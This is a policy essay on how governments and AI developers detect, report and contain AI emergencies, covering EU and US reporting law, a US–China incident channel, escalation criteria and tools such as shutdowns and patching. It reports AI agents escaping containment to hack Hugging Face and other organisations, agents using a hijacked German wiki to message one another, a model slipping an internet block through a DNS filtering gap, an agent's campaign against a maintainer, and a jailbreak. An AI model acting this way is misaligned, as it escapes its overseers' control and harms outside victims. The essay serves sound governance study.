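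OpenAI discovered almost by accident that its own models were responsible for the attack. It did not yet know this when it contacted Hugging Face about the attack on 16 July, according to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Four days later it asked Hugging Face for help cancelling some Hugging Face credentials that its investigation had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them.

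Hugging Face, the victim, gave the first public warning a week after the attack began. It had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Its staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work, so the staff switched to a model running on their own computers. When OpenAI came forward, the two companies gave different accounts of how the agents had got in, so a government that asked for the facts that day would have had to choose between them.

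A legal duty to report the attack could not have made OpenAI give a warning before 20 July, because OpenAI didn't yet know about it. A duty to report that models had got around their confinement might have led to a warning in early July, or even in May, but only if the people who noticed it understood what they had seen and told whoever files the reports.

### What developers have to report

In the European Union, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires them to do so "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies sign voluntarily, sets deadlines in days. In the United States, the main reporting duties come from state laws.

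| Rules | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for the rest |
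| California's SB 53 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require actual harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 | Essentially the same four kinds | 72 hours |

DLA Piper (2025) quotes the European definition, and *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) gives the American deadlines. Some of these deadlines are long for software. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about four days, so a company that knew about it from the first hour could have met a five-day deadline and still reported the attack after it was over.

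Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covered the attack. Fischer and Presta point out that it killed or injured nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure and did no serious harm to property. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but aren't binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI did have to report this incident, but that developers might not have to report future ones.

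MLex (2026) describes another difficulty. The Act exempts research and testing of models that are not yet on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. It is unclear how the Act applies when a model escapes from a closed test.

OpenAI told the AI Office about the attack anyway. According to Fischer and Presta, the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that by mid-October the EU was also investigating Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, whose agents had hacked outside organisations too.

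OpenAI's other reports to Brussels have been uneven. Its agents took over a disused German wiki to pass messages to one another, and the Commission confirmed in September that it had received a report about this but would not say when (The Next Web, *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*). The AI Office knew of another incident, called "RubyGems", and was in contact with OpenAI about it, but a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the company had filed no formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, 2026). Thomas Regnier, the Commission's digital spokesman, said, "We have seen many losses of control recently" (The Star, *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site*, 2026). Since August the EU has been able to fine companies that break the rules, which may make them more careful.

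No US federal law clearly requires a company to report such an escape. California's law does require some reports, but Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that it probably missed this one. Three of its four kinds of incident require harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires no harm but has three conditions:

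1. The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
2. It does so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour.
3. The incident demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

The agents might not count as deceptive if they simply used every available means to solve their task, and in July outsiders couldn't tell whether they had tried to hide their actions. The test was meant to measure hacking in a closed environment, so an attack on a real company probably fell outside its design. The increased risk of catastrophe is the hardest condition to show, since the attack injured nobody and cost relatively little. Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November that no escape had yet clearly met the definition.

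Arnold and Llerena object that a company has to answer these questions before it is required to report, even though reports are meant to help answer them. The WHO's decision chart avoids this problem by treating an unknown cause as a reason to notify. Arnold and Llerena would have companies report unexpected behaviour, dangerous capabilities and security failures even when no harm has resulted.

That would produce many more reports, and engineers would have to write some of them when they should be containing an incident. Arnold and Llerena therefore suggest a short initial notice followed by a full report, with periodic summaries of less urgent events. This seems sensible, though regulators would still need enough skilled staff to recognise urgent notices among routine ones.

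### Where a report stops

A report to Brussels or California doesn't automatically reach any other government. Arnold and Llerena explain that Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission and EU countries share confidential information with a country outside the EU if they have a confidentiality agreement with it. California may pass reports to the US federal government, but its law doesn't mention foreign governments. The International Health Regulations give governments a deadline for telling one another about disease, but no treaty does this for dangerous AI incidents.

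In June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. According to Fischer and Presta, the company waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, which it did by emailing a general public inbox. It later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before completing its investigation.

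OpenAI's decision to wait was understandable because early findings are often wrong. But the Australian government could have checked its own systems during that month if it had known where to look.

Companies also have less respectable reasons to keep quiet. Google's Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it, and Google told the public about it nearly two months later, after the *Wall Street Journal* had asked for comment. A company that reports promptly risks lawsuits, bad publicity and an investigation, much as a country that reports an outbreak risks losing tourism and exports.

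### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have agreed to warn each other about AI incidents, but they have published almost nothing about how they would do so. Scott Bessent announced the American proposal on 20 September 2026, after talks in New York with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng. Bessent called it a "notification mechanism" for incidents that could affect national security (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026). The proposal left out American controls on chip exports, and by the next day China had not said whether it accepted (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026).

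Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to the incident channel at their summit in Washington later that week. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

The two governments describe the agreement in almost the same words. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", while China's State Council called it a channel for "AI incidents". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for artificial intelligence. The difference is probably only in vocabulary, but the governments have not defined an incident and could later disagree about whether an ordinary model counts as super intelligence.

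The announcements left out which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In another speech on 10 November, Bessent spoke of rapid warnings about serious incidents but still described the channel as a plan (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, the public still didn't know who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what a government should do when it received a warning (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Neither side has publicly accepted a duty to answer a warning.

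Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. He also said that American companies needed to stay ahead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. That same week, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to chips. AsiaOne's account of his remarks, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), doesn't mention the incident channel. The two governments had promised another round of their new AI dialogue in November, but by the 17th they had not announced a date. The presidents are due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

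Even a channel with no agreed threshold could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria a government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Suppose the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had broken into a Chinese ministry instead. Chinese officials would have seen someone hacking them from the United States for four days, with no way to know that it was an exam gone wrong. A phone call from Washington might have calmed them.

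But Washington could have made that call only after OpenAI discovered the truth and told the government, and OpenAI discovered it a week after the attack ended. The channel connects two governments, but a company usually has the first evidence, and no federal law clearly requires the company to report it. Chinese officials would also have had to believe the American explanation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests that the two countries begin by exchanging limited, non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could slow even this.

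Regular tests would help too, like the small practice trades on the Federal Reserve's swap lines. An American and a Chinese duty officer could exchange a test message every month at almost no cost, but neither government has announced anything like this.

### Choosing what deserves an alarm

Suppose the two governments, or a larger group, tried to agree on which incidents call for a warning. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, have drafted a set of criteria and tried it on ten incidents. They compared rules from fields such as public health, finance and nuclear safety, considered 27 possible factors and settled on eight criteria, which assessors apply in order:

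1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Do existing rules exclude this kind of incident, as they often do for military uses?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal its weights, or did its developer lose control of it? If so, assessors escalate the incident at once, without waiting for proof of harm.
4. Does it share a cause with earlier incidents, so that assessors should judge them together?
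5. What harm has it done, and how severe is it?
6. Does containing it require help from other countries?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness elsewhere?

An incident can end in one of three ways. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate a response, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is needed.

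| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | State-sponsored hackers' use of Claude; mass production of sexual deepfakes with the chatbot Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; Russian propaganda planted in AI training data |
| Alert (2) | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; an AI agent's public campaign against a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
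| Discard (3) | An alleged plot to use the poison ricin; the Israeli military's reported use of AI to choose targets; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe incidents in which AI clearly played a part, such as the state-sponsored hacking. These incidents also most closely resemble an AI emergency.

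Assessors followed the rules when they discarded these cases, but some of the exclusions raise concerns. They dropped the ricin plot because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. That may have been correct, but in a fast-moving emergency the role of AI could remain uncertain for days, and a government waiting for confirmation would lose that time. Excluding military uses is awkward for a US–China channel, since the incidents most likely to start a conflict may be military ones.

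The criteria nearly missed two cases in which harm built up from many small events. At the peak, people used Grok to produce about 6,700 non-consensual sexual images an hour. OpenAI had estimated that around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Both cases reached the level below "severe" in several categories of harm but "severe" in none, and the scale has no way to add categories together. They were escalated only because the fourth criterion let assessors treat thousands of small events as one. Gomez and colleagues find that the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 have no working equivalent of that criterion.

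Psychological harm spread over months is too slow to count as an AI emergency, but judging incidents one at a time could also hide a fast emergency. If a model broke into a thousand small companies in one morning and did minor damage to each, every incident might fall below a regulator's threshold.

High thresholds can also exclude harmful incidents. A breach that caused 10,000 people real distress could fall far short of California's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The EU's rules for digital failures in finance instead use several smaller measures, including more than 100,000 affected clients, disruption lasting over 24 hours, or effects in at least two member states. A bank can check these during an incident, whereas a developer usually can't see how badly a breach has hurt people abroad.

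Gomez and colleagues trace the missed cases to this lack of information and to poor definitions. A rule about "severe" psychological harm can't work until somebody has defined severity and collected the figures. For most kinds of incident, developers hold almost all the early evidence and have the least reason to report it. But their records wouldn't reveal everything, and would not have exposed the Russian campaign, which intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors identified.

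The exercise has limits, some of which Gomez and colleagues acknowledge. Ten incidents can't represent every risk, and other assessors might have reached different results. The exercise also used incidents that somebody had already noticed and investigated. The assessors asked what evidence had been available at different times, but a desk exercise can't show whether an engineer would recognise that evidence at the time, or whether a company would pass it on.

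The Hugging Face attack happened too late to be included in the study. It would probably have been escalated immediately under the third criterion, because OpenAI had lost control of its agents. But the case of the AI agent that turned on a software maintainer also involved a loss of control, and it received only an alert. Nobody had the facts needed to apply the criteria to the Hugging Face attack before 20 July.

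### Who could declare an AI emergency

No international body has the specific power to declare an AI emergency. The WHO could declare a public health emergency of international concern if somebody used AI to create a dangerous virus, because the International Health Regulations apply to both natural and deliberate outbreaks. The WHO could not do so if an AI model shut down power grids. The UN Security Council can find that almost any event threatens international peace, but the United States and China, where the leading AI developers are based, can each veto that decision.

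The lack of a formal emergency declaration for AI may matter less than it seems, given how little many governments did after the WHO declared COVID-19 a public health emergency of international concern in January 2020. But such a declaration also lets the WHO pass on confidential reports to other governments, and AI incident reports are not automatically shared in this way.

National AI institutes are the most likely source of quick technical help. Ten founding members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the EU but not China, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The network, since renamed to emphasise measurement and evaluation, compares methods for testing models and runs joint tests. Governments did not design it to warn of emergencies, but its members' experts know one another, and similar informal contacts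 helped the central bankers of 2008 and the researchers who stopped WannaCry.

The United Nations General Assembly created two newer bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts and writes an annual report that may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together once a year, and the resolution scheduled its first meeting for Geneva in July 2026. Neither body deals with military AI. An annual report could help governments agree on what an emergency is, but it would not help during a four-day attack.

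The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, keeps a public catalogue of AI incidents. Its entry on the Hugging Face attack, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), is dated 21 July, the day OpenAI told the public about it. An AI system wrote the summary, which comes with a notice that it should not be treated as the official view of the OECD or its members.

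## Who holds the means to contain an AI emergency

The Federal Reserve can contain a dollar panic by creating the dollars that are in short supply, but nobody has a remedy that would work in every AI emergency. The nearest equivalent is a developer's control of the servers that run its model, because the developer can switch the model off for all its customers at once. It can't switch off copies that other people hold, or repair computers that attackers have already broken into.

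Several other tools can help, and different people control them.

| Tool | Who controls it | Speed | Reach abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a model on its developer's servers | The developer, and a government that can give it orders | Hours, in June 2026 | All the developer's customers, but no copies that others hold |
| Halting training | The developer | 35 seconds from the decision, by OpenAI's account | The developer's own research systems |
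| Cutting off computing power | Cloud companies and data-centre owners | Largely untested | Wherever those companies have machines |
| Patching attacked software | Software makers write the repair, and the owner of each machine installs it | Days to months | Every machine whose owner installs the repair |
| Giving defenders a stronger model | The developer, if its government allows it | Weeks to months | The organisations the developer chooses |

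### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 is unusually good at finding software flaws, and Anthropic had released it only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Fable 5, a similar model with safeguards against misuse, had gone on general release a few days earlier. The order applied even to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, so it disabled both models for everyone but kept its other models running.

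The government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* reconstructs the events from press reports. Amazon, and reportedly others, had warned officials about the jailbreak. The officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for all users, and the dispute culminated in a ninety-minute ultimatum.

The danger may have been small. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. According to the company, this turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other companies' models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but Christakis cites a *New York Times* report that some of the officials involved later considered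 the document behind the alarm misleading, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same abilities. If they were right, the withdrawal gave little protection, since an attacker could have used another model.

The legal basis for the order was also uncertain. The Commerce Department, under Secretary Howard Lutnick, used its power to require licences for exports. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order treated using a model over the internet as an export. The department had said in three earlier opinions that using cloud software remotely was not an export. The order also cited a rule about military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to every foreigner. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

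Christakis thinks officials chose export controls because no other law let them act fast enough. The main law on economic emergencies requires a threat from abroad, and the Defense Production Act is better suited to making companies produce things than to making them stop. The United States therefore had no clear legal power to recall a dangerous model from American users. Americans lost access only because Anthropic complied and couldn't tell American users from foreign ones. A developer that could check its customers' nationality might have kept the model running for Americans.

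The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let certain "trusted partners", which Anthropic described as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls entirely, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, according to the German broadcaster DW. By then Anthropic had added filters to block the jailbreak, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

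### What foreign users and governments lost

Foreign customers, like everyone else, lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days. The loss mattered most to people defending computer systems, who had been using the models to find flaws before attackers did. Christakis points out that the order barred French and British defenders from using the models but did not apply to American criminals.

By his account, the US government did not consult or notify its allies. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was arranging access to Mythos at the time. It had a meeting with Anthropic on 18 June, six days after the order. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud* describes the meeting as much more awkward than either side had planned.

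French politicians of almost every party called the order proof that Europe depended too heavily on American technology, and some said Washington had used a "kill switch" against Europe. Within a week, more than 100 American and allied cybersecurity experts had signed an open letter asking the US government to lift the restrictions.

Christakis, who had criticised the order himself, rejects the "kill switch" description because Americans lost the models too. His argument is convincing about the government's motives on 12 June, but it fits the end of the episode less well, since American organisations got Mythos 5 back on 26 June while foreign ones had to wait. A hospital in Lyon would have been without the models whatever Washington intended. The motive still matters for predicting what might happen next time, because a government that merely used a clumsy law might warn its allies, while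 one that wanted to exclude them would not.

Washington has kept control over new models since then. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted, though the company didn't think this "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). In early August the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for advanced models but did not publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary in name only.

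Foreign governments therefore don't know the rules for getting access. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) includes among its unknowns whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with them. The ECB at least has a published contract for its swap line, though the Fed can refuse a loan.

The Federal Reserve calms a panic by supplying more dollars, and a country without a swap line is no worse off than before. In June, by contrast, the US government tried to contain a danger by restricting access to a model, and foreign defenders lost a tool they already had. The government acted within hours, much faster than the Fed in 2007 or the WHO in 2020, but on evidence it never published and may have misread.

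### OpenAI's pause

On 20 September 2026 one of OpenAI's research models got around a block on its internet access. While working on a research question, it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that matches web names to numerical addresses, and used the gap to contact a chatbot outside the company.

OpenAI quickly noticed that a model had escaped containment but was slow to stop the training run. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that an alert went off within 15 minutes and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

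OpenAI suspended training and testing of its most capable models and stopped them from using tools. ChatGPT and the service that other companies build on kept running, according to the Chinese news site Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Work resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates the announcement of the resumption to 23 October. The company decided on the pause itself, which suggests that a developer can halt its most valuable work without waiting for a government.

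OpenAI has since described a system that should stop a model much faster. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and if the system itself goes down, the models stop. This addresses the fault that mattered in September. But the 35-second figure is OpenAI's own, and it covers research systems, where a shutdown doesn't cut off paying customers.

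The 35 seconds also leave out the time it takes to reach a decision. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out the earlier steps. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring picks up something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. If each step took as long as these rules allow, the total would be:

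30 minutes + 30 minutes + 35 seconds ≈ 1 hour

That would still have been a great improvement in July, when the agents attacked Hugging Face for about four days. But it depends on monitoring to detect the problem, and OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. A smaller developer might decide not to pay that.

One company's pause doesn't stop its competitors either. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer. When OpenAI announced this in August, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's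 being responsible*, notes that agreement could be difficult. Competition law is another obstacle, since rivals that agree to slow down may look like a cartel. TechSpot reports that public support for slower development from Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

Halting training would contain an emergency only if the dangerous model were still inside the laboratory. If criminals were using a model that its developer had released months earlier, pausing work on the next one would not stop them.

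### Cutting off computers and repairing software

If a developer couldn't stop its own model, the companies that own the computers it runs on might be able to. OpenAI gets part of its computing power from other firms, and one of its job notices mentions cloud partners, large data-centre companies and other outside operators. Any of them could in principle disconnect the machines it rents to OpenAI.

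There is little experience to show how well a data centre's owner could shut down a dangerous AI model. The owner would have to know which machines were running the model, and shutting down the whole data centre could also disconnect hospitals and banks that use it. A copy on another company's machines would keep running. Haste also leads to mistakes, as when police in France seized servers that were holding back the WannaCry ransomware.

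Computing power gives other countries some influence, because a government can usually enforce its laws in data centres on its own territory. The German Marshall Fund says Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea are all crucial to the supply of advanced chips and the machines that make them. But withholding chips would mostly affect data centres that companies have yet to build, and would have almost no effect on a model that was already running.

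When an AI system is attacking other people's computers, defenders can also repair the flaws it exploits. AI has made finding such flaws much easier. By June 2026, the first organisations with access to Mythos had found more than 10,000 serious ones, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The slow part is now checking each flaw, telling the people responsible for the software, and writing and installing the repair.

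No central authority can do that last step for everyone, which is why WannaCry could still spread after Microsoft had released a repair. Publishing a repair can also help attackers, who can study it to find the flaw and then look for machines that haven't been repaired. In a speech on 5 December 2026, Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, said that defenders were racing to patch AI-discovered flaws before attackers used them. *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* (Constantin, 2026) reports that she expects "a period of broad, complex cyber disruption".

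### Who got Mythos first

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which offered selected organisations early access to its Claude Mythos Preview model to give defenders a head start. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company withheld the model from everyone else because it feared large-scale cyberattacks. The partners named in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* include Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and CrowdStrike, all large American technology companies.

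Anthropic started with about 50 partners and announced about 150 more, based in more than 15 countries, on 2 June. It said it chose the new partners because a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet its security requirements. The second group included more organisations in power, water, health care and communications.

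Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments used every day, but no European institution could see the findings, according to The Next Web. Euro-area finance ministers, the ECB and several EU governments demanded access. Anthropic offered ENISA access at the end of May, almost eight weeks after the model's launch. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that the EU first had to set up a secure way of using the model, and that an ENISA official confirmed in early June that the agency did not yet have access. The American order followed on 12 June.

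Anthropic's choice resembles the Federal Reserve's choice of swap partners in October 2008. Both organisations looked for places where trouble would spread furthest. The Fed's staff required partners to have large economies, much as Anthropic set a threshold of 100 million people. Both also left out institutions that badly wanted to be included, and neither was accountable to them. The ECB has been among the Fed's most favoured partners since 2007, but that did not help it get access to Mythos.

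The comparison fails in several ways. An additional swap line adds little risk for the Fed, because a foreign central bank can't use borrowed dollars to attack the American banking system. But each additional Glasswing partner gives attackers another possible route to Mythos. Anthropic therefore had a stronger reason than the Fed to keep its list short, and its security requirements served a practical purpose.

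Organisations that Anthropic left out could still benefit from the programme. If Apple uses Mythos to repair a flaw in the iPhone, a Chilean bank's employees can install the repair even if the bank has no access to the model. That helps the Chilean bank much more directly than dollars lent to a Swiss bank would. But the Chilean bank would gain nothing if the flaw were in software it had written itself.

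The Fed also leaves the choice of final borrowers to foreign central banks, which know them better. Anthropic chose most of the final users itself, and it is unlikely to know every important piece of software in Portugal or Kenya. ENISA or a national cybersecurity agency could take the central bank's role by checking local systems and sharing what it found. This would require an agreement on who may see the findings, since attackers could use a list of unrepaired flaws.

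Finally, other companies can build models that do similar work, whereas only the Fed can create dollars. OpenAI gave the European Commission access to one of its new models while the Commission was still asking for Mythos, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Competition gives excluded governments an alternative, but it may not be independent of the US government. OpenAI is also American, and within weeks the US government was deciding who could use OpenAI's newest model too.

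### Models that anyone can download

The withdrawal of June 2026 worked because every request to Fable 5 went through servers that Anthropic controlled. Some developers instead publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a model and run it on their own computer. Metreweli said in her speech that "released models cannot be recalled." If the developer later discovers a danger, it can delete the files from its website and publish a safer version, but anyone who has the old one can keep using it.

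Publishing the weights also weakens the other safeguards. A developer that runs its own model can watch for suspicious requests, close a criminal's account and add new filters for every user, as Anthropic did before it brought back Fable 5. Someone who downloads a model can run it without filters and retrain it to answer requests it originally refused.

Companies in several countries publish AI model weights, so no single government could stop the supply. They include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China, Mistral in France, and Meta and OpenAI in the United States, though OpenAI keeps its strongest models private. An American export order doesn't reach the Chinese models. The German Marshall Fund reports that the best of these can do most of what Fable 5 does, though they are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon.

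Governments could limit the damage by pressing websites to take down the model files and cloud companies to refuse to run them, though this would stop careless users more easily than determined ones. The largest models also need expensive specialised chips, so most people can't run them at home. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. But *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the US federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

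Downloadable models have an advantage for countries that depend on foreign suppliers, because no company or government can switch them off from abroad. Hugging Face's staff fell back on one to investigate the July attack. A European defender who had been using such a model in June would have had no interruption. A government that wants a secure supply for its own defenders may therefore welcome downloadable models, even though attackers can use them too.

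How much this matters in an emergency depends on how capable the downloadable models are. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other developers to have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. If one of those developers published its model's weights, attackers could use that model even if Anthropic switched off Mythos.

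## Which pattern different AI emergencies would follow

An AI emergency could unfold like a dollar shortage, an epidemic or the WannaCry attack, depending mostly on who can stop it. The table applies the five parts of a response to four imaginary emergencies.

| | A model on its developer's servers | A model that anyone can download | A wave of software flaws | An incident that the US and China dispute |
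|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who notices | The developer, or a victim | Outside researchers, police or victims | Security researchers, and developers with strong models | The victim sees the damage, and the developer has the records |
| Who decides | The developer or its government | Each government for itself | Each software maker and each owner of a machine | The two presidents |
| Who can act | The developer | Websites, cloud companies, police and suppliers of dangerous materials | Software makers write repairs, and owners install them | The developer and both governments |
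| Who gets help | Every customer, though all of them lose the model | Countries whose partners share experts and warnings | Organisations with early access to strong models, then everyone else | The victim, if the other side shares its records |
| Who must comply | Almost nobody else | Nearly every government | Every owner | Both governments and their armed forces |
| Closest pattern | The Federal Reserve | The WHO | WannaCry, in part | None |

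### A model on its developer's servers

Suppose an American company discovers that its newest model has been putting a security flaw into some of the software it writes for customers in eighty countries. The company can switch off the model within hours, without anyone's permission. This is the kind of AI emergency most like a dollar shortage, because one institution controls the remedy and can protect everyone by using it.

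The resemblance is weaker in other respects. Traders everywhere could see that dollars were getting scarce in March 2020, but only the company can see its own records. Foreign governments would have to wait for the company to tell them, much as they waited for news from Wuhan. Switching off the model wouldn't repair the software that customers already had, so each customer would have to find and remove the flaw.

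The company would have more reason to hesitate than the Federal Reserve. A swap line that nobody needs costs almost nothing, but withdrawing a popular model costs its developer revenue and interrupts work at hospitals and banks that rely on it. The US government could order a withdrawal, as it did in June 2026, but it would probably have to improvise again. According to The Future Society's *AI security policy*, no federal plan covers what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

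If the developer were Chinese, other countries would depend on Beijing for information. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chinese authorities now treat AI incidents, like epidemics and natural disasters, as possible causes of catastrophe. Companies there must assess models before release and report incidents, but preparations for an emergency are much less developed.

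The judgement would change if thieves had a copy of the model, because switching off the servers would cut off honest customers and leave the stolen copy running. The company might not know for days whether a copy existed, since OpenAI took weeks to understand what its own agents had done.

### A model that anyone can download

Suppose researchers in Kenya find that a model people have downloaded millions of times can, after some retraining, help an amateur make a nerve agent. The developer can remove the model from its website but can't delete the copies people already have. Containing the danger would depend on many governments and companies that did nothing to cause it, which is roughly the position the WHO was in once COVID-19 had spread beyond China.

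Websites would have to take down the model's files, cloud companies refuse to run it, and chemical suppliers check their customers more carefully. One website in one uncooperative country could keep the model available to everybody, so removing it is a weakest-link problem. Guarding dangerous chemicals depends less on every country cooperating, since a country that does it well is safer even if its neighbours do it badly.

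A computer file is also less contagious than a virus, because a model does nothing until someone chooses to run it. The danger depends on how many people have both the motive and the equipment to do so. But unlike in a pandemic, a public warning could increase the danger by telling a terrorist which model to download. The researchers might therefore warn only a few governments and large companies at first, and some countries would hear about the danger late.

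Countries with few experts of their own might be able to get help from international bodies. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggests that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and a UN working group on biological risks could share information about such dangers and help their members pool experts and money for a rapid response. Neither body's remit would cover a downloadable model that was good at hacking into power stations.

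An agreement among the companies and governments that control most specialised chips would keep nearly everyone from running the model if it were large enough to need several hundred of those chips, but would achieve very little if the model were small enough to run on a laptop.

### A wave of software flaws

Suppose a new model finds 500 serious flaws in widely used software in a week, and criminals get hold of a model that can find the same ones. Security researchers would start work without waiting for anyone to declare an emergency, as they did with WannaCry. But Marcus Hutchins stopped WannaCry by registering one web address, and no single step like that would stop attacks on 500 separate flaws.

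The number of flaws matters a great deal. Suppose a careful hospital has a 99% chance of repairing any one flaw before attackers can use it. If the flaws are independent of each other, the chance that it repairs all of them in time is:

10 flaws: 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%

500 flaws: 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

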